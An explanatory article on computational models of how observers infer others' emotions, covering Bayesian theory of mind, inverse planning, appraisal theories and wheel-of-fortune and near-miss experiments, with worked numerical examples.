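# Inferring Emotions and Reactions by Inverting Models of Appraisal and Planning

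## What it means to infer feelings from a model of another mind

Inferring feelings from a model of another mind means working out what someone feels from what they wanted, what they expected and what then happened. People do this often and with little effort. They also reason the other way, from a visible reaction back to the event, wish or expectation that would explain it. Cognitive scientists have built formal models of both abilities. Most of these models assume that people hold a rough theory of what causes emotions and what emotions cause, and can reason through it in either direction.

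Suppose Maya opens an exam result on her phone while her friend Tom sits beside her. Tom knows that Maya needs a pass to graduate and that she left the exam sure she had failed. If he sees a pass on the screen, he can predict joy, relief and a good deal of surprise before she reacts. He is reasoning forward from the event and her wants and expectations to her feelings. If he cannot see the screen but sees her face fall, he reasons backward and concludes that she probably failed. If he sees both the pass and her face fall, he already knows the outcome, so he revises his view of Maya instead and concludes that she must have wanted a better grade than he thought.

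Researchers call Tom the *observer*, Maya the *target*, and his judgement of what she feels an *emotion attribution*. In *Affective cognition*, Ong, Zaki and Goodman (2015) proposed that term for reasoning about emotions in general, which covers much more than recognising an emotion from a face. *Formalizing emotion concepts within a Bayesian model of theory of mind* (Saxe and Houlihan, 2017) gives the example of a friend who feels smug about getting up early. Her face and posture show only that she feels something mild and pleasant. To infer smugness, an observer has to know that she chose to get up early, rather than being woken by a screaming baby, and that she used the extra hours well.

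On this account, an event is connected to a feeling by an *appraisal*, an evaluation of the event against the person's goals and expectations, such as "wanted" or "unexpected". Appraisals spare observers from having to memorise the emotional consequences of every possible event, which nobody could do. Spilling a coffee, missing a bus and falling off a bicycle have little in common physically. But as Ong and colleagues pointed out in 2015, all three are unexpected losses (of coffee, time and health), and an observer who sees them that way can predict similar feelings for each. Psychologists disagree about which appraisals a theory should include.

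### The theory belongs to the observer

An *intuitive theory of emotion* is an observer's mental model of what causes emotions and what emotions cause. It counts as a theory because it contains concepts (anger, goal, belief) and causal links among them, so the observer can use it to explain as well as predict. Few people could write theirs down, because intuitive theories are mostly not open to introspection.

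Such a theory may be false. Ong, Zaki and Goodman (2018), in *Computational Models of Emotion Inference in Theory of Mind*, distinguish two errors an observer can make when appraising a situation on a target's behalf. The observer may attend to the wrong features, as when someone applies the emotional norms of one culture to a person from another. Or the observer may attend to the right features but have the wrong facts about the target's mind. Suppose Bob learns that Sally has just received a glowing performance review, and he believes she had no idea it was coming. He will predict surprise, but if she had known for a week, he will be wrong even if his theory is sensible. Saxe and Houlihan add that people are also biased to assume that others share their desires and values, and to underestimate how well others recover from significant events.

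Most of the models describe only how observers think emotions work, which may differ from how emotions do work. In *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind*, Houlihan, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2023) state that they compared their model's predictions with those of human observers and did not test the accuracy of either. A model that matches observers perfectly will also reproduce all their mistakes. Testing whether the observers are right requires evidence from the people whose emotions are being inferred.

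### Bayes' rule

Tom's backward reasoning is uncertain, so a model of it must represent uncertainty. The usual choice is to treat a probability as a *degree of belief*, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how confident someone is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, most Bayesians accept two core norms. First, degrees of belief across a set of exclusive and exhaustive possibilities must add up to 1. Second, when evidence comes in, a reasoner should drop the possibilities it rules out and rescale the rest, keeping their proportions.

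Bayes' rule follows from this. For a hypothesis *h* and data *d*,

P(h | d) = P(d | h) × P(h) / P(d),

where the upright bar means "given". P(h) is the *prior*, the degree of belief in the hypothesis before the data; P(d | h) is the *likelihood*, the probability of the data if the hypothesis were true; and P(h | d) is the *posterior*, the degree of belief afterwards. P(d) is the sum of likelihood times prior over all the hypotheses, and it makes the posteriors add up to 1.

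Put some invented numbers on the exam. Before looking at Maya's face, Tom thinks there is a 20% chance that she failed and an 80% chance that she passed. He believes that she would look downcast with probability 0.9 after a fail and 0.1 after a pass. When he sees her downcast, his belief that she failed should be

(0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.18 / 0.26 ≈ 0.69.

If Maya were a star student with a 2% chance of failing, the same face would raise Tom's belief that she failed to only about 16%. His inference also depends on what she wants. If her chance of failing were 20% again but she needed a distinction, so that she would look downcast after half of all passes, the same face would raise his belief to 31%.

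Ong and colleagues make the same point in words. Someone finds a friend crying and wonders whether she failed an exam. She is conscientious, so failing would certainly make her cry, but she is no longer taking classes. The likelihood is high but the prior is close to zero, so the observer should move on to other explanations.

Research from 1972 gives reason to doubt that people reason like this. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky showed that people judging probabilities tend to focus on the evidence in front of them and neglect base rates. If Tom ignored his priors, he would be 90% sure that Maya had failed, whether or not she was a star student. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, defenders of Bayesian models reply that Kahneman and Tversky asked for explicit judgements about stated probabilities, and that the models have predicted people's answers well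 in more ordinary tasks, such as deciding whether one thing causes another. Defenders also claim less for the models than critics sometimes suppose. The models describe which conclusion follows from a person's assumptions and evidence, but don't specify the mental process the person uses to reach it.

The priors are harder to settle, because Bayes' rule doesn't specify them and philosophers still dispute whether anything beyond consistency constrains them. Someone modelling an observer has a narrower problem, since the relevant priors are the ones the observer actually holds. The modeller must still measure those beliefs, set them through the design of the experiment, or guess them and test the guess against data.

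### Inverse planning

So far, Tom has simply known what Maya wants. In life, observers often learn what people want by watching what they do, and *inverse planning* is a model of how. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) begins with a woman who is walking down a street, pauses, turns and runs the other way. She may be erratic, she may have changed her mind about where to go, or she may have just posted a letter and be rushing to her next errand.

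To weigh such explanations, an observer needs a forward model of choice, one that starts from a goal and gives the probability of each action. In Baker and colleagues' version every step costs the walker something, 1 for a straight step and √2 for a diagonal one, until the walker reaches the goal. A rational walker therefore takes the shortest path. Real walkers do so only roughly, and the model allows for this by making better steps more probable instead of certain:

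P(action | goal, surroundings) ∝ exp(β × value of the action).

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", and the value of an action is the negative of the cost that the walker can expect after taking it. The number β sets how reliable the walker is. At β = 0 the steps are random; at a high β the walker hardly ever strays. Bayes' rule then inverts the model:

P(goal | actions, surroundings) ∝ P(actions | goal, surroundings) × P(goal | surroundings).

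The likely goals are the ones that were plausible to begin with and would have led a roughly rational person to do what this person did.

Baker and colleagues tested the idea on 16 people, who watched small circles, described to them as aliens, move through mazes towards one of three marked goals and rated at various points how likely each goal was. Some mazes had a solid wall in the way, and others had a wall with a gap. People took into account the path that a circle had passed up, so when it went around a wall that had a gap, they thought it less likely to be heading for the goal that the gap offered a shortcut to. The version of the model that best fitted these ratings allowed goals to change occasionally along the way, and it did better than a rule of thumb based only on the latest movement.

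In the maze model, the walkers see the whole maze, so they never hold a false belief, and an observer only has to infer where they are going. Inferring emotions requires more, because surprise depends on what the target expected, and guilt or envy on what the target cares about in other people. Houlihan and colleagues therefore infer a richer set of preferences and beliefs from a person's choice, and then calculate from these how the person would evaluate the outcome. They call the results *computed appraisals*, to distinguish them from *reverse appraisal*, which starts from the emotion or its expression and works back to the appraisal behind it. If Tom had never heard of Maya's plans to graduate, but had seen her turn down every party for a month to revise, he could have inferred that she badly wanted the grade, and from that how upset she would be if she failed. Her reaction to the result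 gives him evidence that he could not have got from watching her revise.

### One causal graph, seven kinds of inference

The 2018 review by Ong and colleagues presents the observer's theory in a single diagram. The target's emotion depends on the outcome of an event and on the target's beliefs and desires. The emotion leads to expressions, such as a smile or a tone of voice, and to intentional actions. Actions lead to new outcomes and to changed beliefs and desires, and the cycle starts again. The observer can see outcomes, expressions and actions. Beliefs, desires and emotions are *latent*, meaning the observer has to infer them.

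Arrows in the diagram run from cause to effect, but inference can run in either direction. Ong and colleagues therefore built a taxonomy by listing every inference that has emotion as one of its variables, and arrived at 47. This total follows if beliefs and desires count as one item, which leaves four items besides the emotion. An observer can infer the emotion from any combination of one or more of the four, which makes 15 inferences. The observer can also use the emotion, alone or with any of the other three items, to infer one of the four, which makes 4 × 8 = 32.

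Of the 47 inferences, 26 are redundant, which leaves 21. In the graph, an outcome affects the face only through the emotion, so once Tom knows that Maya is sad, knowing her exam result doesn't help him predict her expression. Other inferences are not redundant. Even when Tom knows that Maya is sad, learning that she passed makes it more likely that she wanted a higher grade, because the outcome and her desires jointly explain her sadness.

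Ong and colleagues sorted the 21 into six categories and then added a seventh, counterfactual reasoning, by hand. The examples here are theirs.

| Kind of inference | From what to what | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion recognition | Expression or action to emotion | A smile suggests happiness |
| Third-person appraisal | Outcome, beliefs and desires to emotion | Someone who loses a wallet probably feels sad |
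| Inferring causes of emotions | Emotion back to outcome | Someone sad may have lost a wallet |
| Emotional cue integration | Several cues, perhaps conflicting, to emotion | Someone loses a wallet and smiles: happy or sad? |
| Reverse appraisal | Emotion, with or without the outcome, back to beliefs and desires | Surprise and happiness at a gift suggest that it was unexpected and wanted |
| Prediction | Emotion to expression or action | Someone angry will probably scold others |
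| Counterfactual reasoning | Actual outcome and emotion to the emotion in a different case | With the wallet safe, its owner would not be sad |

Cue integration accounts for ten of the 21. By 2018, research had covered the categories very unevenly. Ong and colleagues knew of no computational work on counterfactual reasoning about emotions, and several earlier models had assumed that observers read faces without error.

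The tidy count works only if beliefs and desires affect action solely through emotion, which is an odd assumption about someone revising for an exam. In the maze model, the goal drives the action directly, and Ong and colleagues noted in 2015 that goals would influence a target's actions as well as emotions. The graph is one proposal about what observers believe, and its arrows are open to dispute.

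### Where the approach comes from

The link from events to feelings in these models comes from appraisal theory. Psychologists since Magda Arnold in 1960 have used the theory to explain people's own emotions, but here it describes what observers suppose is happening in someone else's mind.

The interest in what observers suppose goes back to the psychologist Fritz Heider, whose *The Psychology of Interpersonal Relations* appeared in 1958. Heider argued that people's everyday psychology guides how they treat one another, and that researchers must therefore study it "regardless of whether its assumptions and principles prove valid". He already saw perceiving a person as a causal inference, from behaviour back to beliefs, desires and sentiments. But Reisenzein and Rudolph, in *The Discovery of Common-Sense Psychology*, argue that Heider's main aim was the more ambitious one of developing a scientific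 psychology from the common-sense one. The Bayesian modellers don't need to share that aim, since their models may be good accounts of observers even if common sense is wrong about emotion.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett contributed the principle of rationality, which holds that people expect others to pursue their desires efficiently given their beliefs. Baker and colleagues describe inverse planning as this principle run in reverse. The 2015 paper on affective cognition then brought emotion into the same Bayesian framework.

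*Beyond Context to Cognitive Appraisal* (2025) applies the framework to language models, testing whether they can infer emotions from a situation and outcomes from an emotion. *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (2026) identifies a limit of the causal graphs described above. In one of its examples, Zoe hopes to run into Ali at a bar, so she guesses where he works from where she met him yesterday and picks tonight's bar accordingly. No single causal graph of this kind can represent her choice, because her choice depends on her own inference about Ali. Predicting how Zoe will feel if Ali doesn't appear therefore requires modeling her model of him.

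## Choosing the appraisals, emotion words and causal links

A model of Tom's reasoning about Maya needs a definite list of appraisals before it can calculate anything, and a list of emotion words so that we can compare its answers with his. Both lists limit what the model can get right. Without a variable for who caused an event, it cannot separate anger from sadness, and if "guilt" is missing from the emotion words, it will label guilty people as sad or ashamed.

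Most modellers take their appraisals from psychologists' theories, assuming that observers sort events much as the psychologists do. Those theories differ even over an ordinary event like a missed promotion. Suppose Maya, now a few years into a job, hopes for a promotion and doesn't get it.

### Four theories and a missed promotion

Ortony, Clore and Collins, in *The Cognitive Structure of Emotions* (1988), sort emotions by what a person is reacting to. People are pleased or displeased at events, approve or disapprove of what agents do, and like or dislike objects. Maya's disappointment is a reaction to an event. If she also disapproves of how her manager behaved, her displeasure and disapproval together make anger. Ortony and colleagues leave facial expressions and bodily feelings out of their definitions, arguing that these vary too much with intensity and do too little to distinguish emotions.

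The psychologists Craig Smith and Phoebe Ellsworth looked for dimensions instead of branches. In 1985 they asked people to recall times when they had felt each of 15 emotions and to rate the situations. The ratings fell along six dimensions: pleasantness, expected effort, attention, certainty, whether oneself or someone else was responsible, and whether people or impersonal circumstances were in control. In *From Appraisal to Emotion*, Ellsworth and Smith (1988) report that pleasantness explained the most variation across all 15 emotions but did little to separate the unpleasant ones from each other, which responsibility did best. On this account, Maya will feel guilt or shame if she blames herself, anger if she blames her manager, and sadness if she blames a hiring freeze.

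Their 1988 study reversed the procedure. Each of 240 students recalled an unpleasant experience that fitted a given appraisal, such as feeling responsible for what was happening, and then rated how well 25 emotion words described it. Responsibility and control were associated with different levels of anger, guilt and sadness, as predicted. Certainty and attention did not produce the predicted differences, such as uncertainty distinguishing fear from other emotions. These results are a reason to include responsibility before certainty in a model with only a few variables.

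Klaus Scherer's longer list covers how relevant the event is, what it implies, whether the person can cope with it, and how it compares with norms. Rage and sadness both begin with an event that matters and blocks a goal. In Scherer's profile for rage, someone else caused the event on purpose and the person feels a good deal of control and power. In his profile for sadness, the cause is chance, and control and power are very low. Maya's reaction would depend partly on whether she could appeal against the decision, which Smith and Ellsworth's six dimensions don't cover directly.

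The belief-desire theory that Reisenzein defends in *Emotions as metarepresentational states of mind* (2009) needs far fewer variables. It makes a core set of emotions depend only on how strongly someone believes (from 0 to 1) that an event will happen or has happened, and how much they want it (negative if they want to avoid it).

| Emotion | What the person believes and wants | Strength rises with |
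|---|---|---|
| Hope | A wanted event is possible | Belief × desire |
| Fear | An unwanted event is possible | Belief × aversion |
| Happiness | A wanted event has certainly happened | Desire |
| Unhappiness | An unwanted event has certainly happened | Aversion |
| Surprise | Something the person believed turns out false | Earlier belief |
| Disappointment | A wanted event that seemed possible won't happen | Earlier belief × desire |
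| Relief | An unwanted event that seemed possible won't happen | Earlier belief × aversion |

Suppose Maya thought the promotion was 80% likely and wanted it at 50 on a scale up to 100. In the simplest version of the theory, her hope was 0.8 × 50 = 40. When she learns she didn't get it, her disappointment is 40, equal to the hope it replaces, and her surprise is 0.8. If missing the promotion is as bad as getting it would have been good, her unhappiness is 50. If she had put her chances at 10%, her disappointment would be only 5 and her surprise 0.1, but she would be just as unhappy. Reisenzein reports that a 2006 experiment with money lotteries, in which people rated their surprise, disappointment and relief, supported several of these formulas even for individual participants.

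The table has no place for blame, but Reisenzein accounts for anger through the content of the desires. If Maya wants managers to follow fair rules and comes to believe that hers didn't, people call this frustrated desire indignation. Envy is unhappiness at a colleague's good fortune. This keeps the calculation simple, but the model has to include every desire Maya has about rules, colleagues and her own conduct.

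Reisenzein disagrees with the other theories about whether a person must also judge the event as good or bad for them. Most people value their health and believe that they are healthy, but the thought rarely brings them joy. His explanation is that the desire was fulfilled long ago, so the thought changes nothing. For someone modelling an observer, this argument favours computing emotions from changes in what the target believes, rather than only from how good the target's situation is.

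### Writing the appraisals by hand

Computer scientists were the first to need exact definitions, because a program cannot run on a verbal theory. Marsella and Gratch (2009), in *EMA* (short for "emotion and adaptation"), describe a program that keeps an explicit plan of the situation and derives appraisals from it. They illustrate it with an incident in their laboratory, when a pigeon flew in through the window while they were filming two actors. Within 2.6 seconds, an actor with an umbrella looked surprised and then afraid, raised the umbrella to strike, lowered it, and moved forward, smiling and voicing concern for the bird.

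Marsella and Gratch represent the state of the world as a list of statements, such as that the bird is approaching and the umbrella is raised. Each action has conditions and effects. For example, striking requires a raised umbrella and a bird within reach, and has an 80% chance of stopping the bird. The program also stores how much the actor values each state, how likely it is, and who intends to do what. It can derive desirability from the values, likelihood from the probabilities, and blame from the record of causes and intentions.

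The same clip fits Scherer's theory that people check relevance, implications, coping and norms in a fixed order. Surprise would come from the first check and concern for the bird from the last. Marsella and Gratch argue that appraisal is instant and covers everything at once, and that the feelings arrive in sequence only because the actor needs time to work out what is happening. They concede that no single clip can settle this, since anyone who assumes several interacting processes can adjust them to fit almost any sequence.

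Instead of a plan, other programs use an agent that cannot see the whole state of its world. The agent assigns probabilities to the possible states and chooses actions based on their expected long-run reward, as in a partially observable Markov decision process. It can appraise events by comparing them with its own plans and expectations, and it can use models of other agents to appraise events from their point of view. One example is PsychSim, by David Pynadath and Stacy Marsella, which predicts others' emotions by running its own emotion mechanism in simulation (Reisenzein, Hudlicka and colleagues, 2013, *Computational Modeling of Emotion*).

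All of these programs need a person to write the rules, and the theories leave much of the detail open. Kaptein, Broekens and colleagues found appraisal theories too vague to program unambiguously, so they based their framework for software agents on the belief-desire theory instead. There is little evidence that the rules match people. Marsella and Gratch cite earlier work in which EMA's output agreed with the reports of people who imagined slowly unfolding situations. Houlihan and colleagues wrote in 2023 that they knew of no test comparing the agents that plan under uncertainty with human judgements. Hand-coding also doesn't explain how Tom works out what Maya wants, because in EMA the programmer specifies what the actor wants, such as not being hurt.

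### Asking people to rate the appraisals

Instead of using rules, a modeller can ask people how they saw an event. The best-known demonstration is Scherer and Meuleman (2013), *Human Emotion Experiences Can Be Predicted on Theoretical Grounds*, which used 13 emotion words. Houlihan and colleagues summarise it as a classifier that used 25 appraisal ratings to pick the right emotion, out of 14, for 51% of 6,000 real events. Their figure of 14 may come from a smaller system with 14 emotions that Scherer published in 1993.

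On a website, 5,969 people each described an emotional event from their own life, chose one or two of the 13 emotion words for it, and answered 25 questions about how they had appraised it. The system's profile of expected answers for each emotion was set in advance from Scherer's theory, not learned from data. The system weighted each person's answers, skipped questions on which the theory made no prediction, added up the differences from each profile, and chose the emotion with the closest profile.

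The system's first choice matched a word the person had used in 51% of cases, compared with about 15% expected from guessing. Only 7% were complete matches, and in the other 44% the system matched one of two words. When it missed, it often still chose the right family of emotions, but how often varied widely by family. It placed 71% of happy events correctly and 71% of those involving fear, anxiety, sadness or despair, but only 37% for the anger family and 5% (23 of 472 events) for shame and guilt. It put most of the misplaced anger and guilt events in the fear-and-sadness family. The system was therefore weakest on the emotions that depend on blame, where Ellsworth and Smith had found appraisals most informative. The theoretical profiles for sadness and anxiety agreed least with people's answers, and Scherer and Meuleman concluded that these profiles need substantial revision.

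Another worry about the 51% is that people chose their emotion word before they answered the 25 questions, so someone who had picked "rage" may have given the answers that go with the word. Scherer and Meuleman can't rule this out, but think it unlikely, because people had already described the event in detail and 72% of them wanted a second word. On average, people's answers about their own events correlated at 0.63 with ratings of the words' meanings from a separate study, and at 0.54 with the theory's predictions. Scherer and Meuleman read the higher figure as a sign that appraisals are built into the words, but one would also expect it if people had based their answers on the words.

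This matters a great deal for a theory of emotion but much less for a theory of observers. If "rage" brings to mind an intentional offence by somebody else, a model of Tom should include that association in his intuitive theory, whether or not it describes enraged people correctly.

Collecting ratings takes time, since somebody must answer 25 questions about every event. Ratings also leave out a step that observers perform easily. Someone who rates Maya's missed promotion as unexpected and unfair has already worked out what she expected and what she thinks is fair, and a model that starts from the ratings does not explain how they did it.

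### Calculating the appraisals

Houlihan and colleagues try to supply that step by computing appraisals. Once the model has inferred a person's wants and beliefs, it uses only a few general operations to work out how much the outcome is worth to that person, how far it departs from what they expected, and how it compares with what would have happened if someone had chosen differently. People don't have to rate anything or write a rule for each appraisal.

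The drawback is that this approach needs a model of how people choose in the particular situation. Houlihan and colleagues could build one for a television game with two players, two possible choices and a known sum of money. To do the same for Maya, they would need to know her manager's motives, her rivals' records and whatever she was told last year. The model also has to learn from observers' judgements how its appraisals combine into 20 emotions, so it explains how an observer gets from an event to an appraisal better than it explains what the word "envy" means.

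### The direction of the arrows

Theorists disagree about whether an appraisal causes an emotion, forms part of it, or is the emotion itself. Marsella and Gratch treat appraisals as causes, and Reisenzein treats beliefs and desires as causes. Questionnaires like Scherer and Meuleman's can't settle the question, because respondents recall the appraisal and the feeling together. Someone modelling an observer doesn't have to settle it, because the model represents the observer's beliefs about what causes what.

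Arrows from emotions back to beliefs and desires are harder to leave out. In EMA, a bad feeling can prompt the agent to act on the world, give up a goal or talk itself out of a belief, after which it appraises the situation again. People do this too. Suppose Maya decides, a week after the news, that she never really wanted the promotion. If Tom's theory has arrows only from desires to emotions, he will see that she is calm and conclude that she never cared much about it. A model that treats the target's wants as fixed can't represent her change of mind, but the diagram that Ong and colleagues use can, because in it an emotion can lead to changed beliefs and desires at the next step.

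### How many emotions?

Some researchers describe feelings with only two numbers, *valence* (how pleasant the feeling is) and *arousal* (how activated the person feels). These are easy to collect and to compare across languages, but they leave out distinctions that observers care about. For example, anger and fear are both unpleasant and activated, but Tom would treat an angry Maya differently from a frightened one.

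Using few dimensions is convenient, and it also has theoretical support. Constructionists such as James Russell and Lisa Feldman Barrett doubt that anger, fear and sadness are separate natural kinds, each with its own signature in the face, body and brain. In their view, people have a general state of feeling, roughly valence and arousal, and make it into an instance of anger by applying a concept learned from their language and culture. If the constructionists are right, a fixed list of emotions would reflect the vocabulary of whoever drew it up.

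Appraisal theory doesn't require fixed emotion categories. Scherer and Meuleman hold that appraisals combine into an almost unlimited variety of states, that only the most common clusters have names, and that people choose a name by finding the nearest prototype. Their data fit this view, since people used 77 of the 78 possible pairs of emotion words, all except fear with contempt. They also cite the study of word meanings, which covered 24 emotion words in 25 languages. A statistical classifier identified the words 82% of the time from 142 features, including bodily reactions and expressions, and 71% of the time from the 31 appraisal features alone.

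The reply shows that emotion words follow appraisals closely. It doesn't show that appraisals produce the feelings, and a constructionist could accept all these numbers as a description of learned concepts. The disagreement matters less for a model of an observer, because Tom does think in terms of anger and guilt, wherever he got the concepts. The constructionist objection still matters for the choice of words, because a list made for English speakers may not suit observers elsewhere.

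The safest output is probably a graded strength for each of many emotion words, because a reader can average these to get valence but can't recover guilt from valence and arousal. The words still need to be chosen carefully. Scherer and Meuleman's website didn't offer "embarrassment", "gratitude", "jealousy" or "envy", so people who had felt one of these had to choose something else, which may account for some of the pairs.

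Besides emotion words, a model could also predict what an observer does next, such as whether Tom rings Maya that evening or leaves her alone. Nearly all research on how people perceive emotions uses words, according to *A Case for Moving Beyond Verbal Labeling in Facial Expression Perception Research* (2026). Even in an experiment on approach and avoidance, participants had to name the emotion. They were quicker with angry faces when pushing a joystick away and with fearful faces when pulling it closer.

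## Predicting feelings from the outcome of a gamble

A wheel of fortune is much easier to model than Maya's promotion. If she spins one for money, Tom can assume she wants to win more rather than less, as nearly everyone does. He also knows what she should expect, because each sector shows a prize and its width shows the odds. A researcher can vary the prizes and odds separately, so that $60 is the best prize on one wheel and the worst on another. If observers predict different feelings for the same $60 win, the amount won can't explain the difference.

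In the first experiment of their 2015 paper, Ong and colleagues recruited 100 people online to watch stick figures spin such a wheel, divided into three sectors. Each observer watched ten figures and, after each spin, rated how happy, sad, angry, surprised, fearful, disgusted, content and disappointed the figure felt, from 1 to 9. The researchers built 18 wheels with no negative prizes and used them to make 50 scenarios, each pairing one wheel with one of its prizes. They chose the prizes so that the amount won was only weakly correlated (0.3) with the wheel's average payout. The computer picked scenarios without regard to the width of the sector, so unlikely prizes came up as often as likely ones. Observers had no obvious way to notice this, and the researchers assumed they believed the wheel was fair.

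### Seven candidate features

Before looking at the ratings, the researchers listed seven features of a spin that observers might use. For each emotion, they started with all seven and removed, one at a time, those that did not significantly improve the prediction. They later repeated the analysis after adding trials from two more experiments, using only those in which observers saw the wheel without a face or remark. The combined set had 3,048 trials from 690 people.

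| Feature | How it is computed | Emotions it helped predict, first experiment | Emotions it helped predict, pooled data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount won | The prize in dollars | Five of eight | Seven of eight |
| Prediction error | Amount won minus the wheel's average payout | All eight | Five of eight |
| Size of the prediction error | The same number without its sign | All eight | Seven of eight |
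| Regret | Amount won minus the largest prize on the wheel | Surprise | Surprise, contentment |
| Relief | Amount won minus the smallest prize on the wheel | Surprise | Contentment |
| Chance of that prize | Logarithm of the sector's share of the wheel | Surprise, happiness | Surprise |
| Near miss | Closeness to the next sector, weighted by the difference in prize | None | Happiness |

Only the first three features helped predict most of the emotions, and the researchers built their model on those. The "regret" in the table is narrower than everyday regret because it is based on comparing prizes on a wheel that the figure has already spun, whereas psychologists mostly use the word for regretting a choice.

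The failure of regret and relief as predictors is weaker evidence against them than it seems. On any one wheel, the amount won, the prediction error, regret and relief all rise together, dollar for dollar, because each is the prize minus a constant (zero, the wheel's average, its largest prize or its smallest). The data can separate them only through comparisons between the 18 wheels. When all seven features were included together in the pooled data, the prediction error was significant only for disappointment, although it remained significant for five emotions after weaker terms were removed. For contentment, a model with regret and relief in place of the prediction error fitted almost exactly as well as the three-feature model. The ratings are good evidence that observers judge a prize against the rest of the wheel, but weaker evidence that they judge it against the average.

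### The equation at work

For each emotion, the model is a weighted sum:

emotion = b₀ + b₁ × win + b₂ × PE + b₃ × |PE| + noise

Here *win* is the amount won, PE is the prediction error, and |PE| is its absolute value. The *b*s are coefficients estimated from the ratings separately for each emotion. The noise term represents how far a rating may differ from the prediction, which matters when an observer infers a hidden prize from a feeling. In the pooled data, the coefficients for happiness were 0.0405 for the amount won, 0.036 for the prediction error and −0.015 for its absolute value.

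Suppose Maya spins a wheel with prizes of $25, $60 and $100 on sectors of equal width. The expected payout is (25 + 60 + 100) / 3, or about $61.67, so $60 is slightly less than the expected payout. Each prize contributes to her predicted happiness as follows, leaving out the constant b₀, which is the same for all three.

| Prize | Prediction error | From the amount won | From the prediction error | From its size | Total |
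|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $25 | −$36.67 | 1.01 | −1.32 | −0.55 | −0.86 |
| $60 | −$1.67 | 2.43 | −0.06 | −0.03 | 2.34 |
| $100 | $38.33 | 4.05 | 1.38 | −0.58 | 4.85 |

If the wheel stops on $100 instead of $60, Tom should rate Maya about 2.5 points happier. If it stops on $25 instead of $60, he should rate her about 3.2 points less happy, even though the difference in money is smaller ($35 rather than $40). Ong and colleagues get 2.46 for the first difference in happiness because they treat $60 as exactly the average.

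The last term causes the asymmetry. When the prediction error is positive, it equals its size, so the two slopes add to 0.036 − 0.015 = 0.021 points of happiness per dollar. When it is negative, its size has the opposite sign, so the second slope is subtracted, giving 0.036 + 0.015 = 0.051 points per dollar. For a prize of a given amount, falling $10 short of the average therefore lowers Maya's predicted happiness by about half a point, while beating it by $10 raises it by about a fifth of a point. Economists call this pattern *loss aversion*. It is part of prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people value gambles, in which outcomes count as gains or losses from a reference point and losses weigh more. No one loses money on these wheels, so a "loss" here is a prize below the average. The ratings are evidence only that observers expect gamblers to react this way.

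With the prize again held fixed, the same arithmetic on the slopes from the first experiment gives about half a point more anger for a $10 shortfall and no change in anger for a $10 windfall. Disappointment rises by two thirds of a point with the shortfall but falls by only a fifth of a point with the windfall. Surprise rises by a quarter of a point with the shortfall and by half a point with the windfall.

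Some of this asymmetry may come from the rating scale, which stops at 1 and 9. With the constant and slopes from the first experiment, the equation predicts a happiness of 9.0 for the $100 prize on Maya's wheel, so observers couldn't rate a luckier winner higher. Most figures were hardly angry to begin with, so their anger ratings could hardly go lower. These limits would flatten the response to good news for both emotions, even if observers thought gains and losses mattered equally.

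Surprise fits the three features worst. In the first experiment it depended on all seven features except the near miss, and observers expected more of it when the sector was narrow. In the pooled data it depended only on the size of the prediction error, the chance of the prize and the regret term, and not on the amount won. This roughly agrees with the belief-desire theory, in which surprise depends only on earlier belief, but the regret term means that observers expected slightly more surprise the closer a prize came to the best one on the wheel.

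### Two dimensions of feeling

The eight ratings for a spin overlap considerably, since observers who think a figure is happy will rarely also think it is sad. To see how much independent information the ratings contained, Ong and colleagues ran a principal component analysis, which finds a few weighted combinations of the ratings that account for most of their variation. The first component explained 59% of the variance, the second 16%, and each of the others less than 10%.

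The first component rose with happiness and contentment and fell with every negative emotion, so the researchers interpreted it as valence. It correlated with the prediction error at 0.74. In the second component, all the emotions moved in the same direction, which suggests overall intensity, or arousal. Its correlation with the size of the prediction error was much weaker, at 0.28.

Observers' theories of emotion may have more than the two dimensions found here, since a wheel gives observers little reason to use others. Nobody is to blame for where the wheel stops, so observers had no grounds for separating anger from sadness, and the eight emotion words included neither guilt nor envy. Predicted ratings of fear were close to the bottom of the scale whatever the prize. Ong and colleagues suggest that the narrow setting may explain why the second component was so small, although they also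 think it possible that valence would dominate in richer situations.

### Near misses

In 1982 Kahneman and Tversky asked people to compare two travellers who had missed their flights, one by five minutes and the other by thirty. People thought the first would feel worse. One explanation is that the first traveller can easily imagine having acted differently, such as by leaving home a little earlier. Such a thought about what would have happened otherwise is called a *counterfactual*. If near misses feel worse only because people could have acted differently, they should not matter when a gamble is decided by spinning a wheel, because no one can control the result.

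*Near-misses sting even when they are uncontrollable* (Ong, Goodman and Zaki, 2015) tested this with a die. Two characters each needed a six to win; Jacob rolled a one and Alex a five. Of the 147 people who passed the attention check, 107 said that both felt equally bad, 30 thought that Alex felt worse and 10 thought that Jacob did. People also rated Alex as more disappointed, but their ratings of the two did not differ on the other five emotions. When they explained their answers, 84 people pointed out that both men had lost, and 40 mentioned how close Alex had come. Most observers, then, do not apply a near-miss rule to a die, but those who see a difference usually think that the person who came closer feels worse, as the rule predicts.

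A second experiment tested why near misses matter when the outcome is due to chance. Twenty numbered cards lay face down in a grid, and characters won if they found the 10. In one version, the characters chose which card to turn over. Scott turned over the 19, which was right beside the 10, while Frank turned over the 11, on the far side of the grid. Observers tended to think Scott felt worse. In the other version, the characters guessed the number on a card the game had already picked, and observers thought Frank, who guessed 11, felt worse than Scott, who guessed 19. Closeness mattered most on the dimension the character had chosen, position or number, even though the choice could not improve the odds.

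This fits the idea that observers attribute an *illusion of control* to gamblers, but it doesn't show whether observers themselves believe that a gambler can influence chance or correctly recognize that gamblers feel as if they can. Ong and colleagues cite earlier findings that people gamble for longer after near misses as evidence for the second explanation. The evidence for either explanation is uneven, because in the version where characters chose a position, the difference appeared only when observers had to say who felt worse, and not in any of the separate emotion ratings.

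To measure the size of the effect, the researchers went back to the wheel, where the pointer stops at a random place within its sector. They defined

near miss = (difference in prize between the next sector and this one) / (distance to the edge)

where the distance runs from 0 at the edge of the sector to 0.5 at its centre. Dividing by the distance makes the effect grow sharply near the edge. On its own the first experiment was too small to reveal any effect, but in the pooled data the term predicted happiness, with a slope of −0.0000332.

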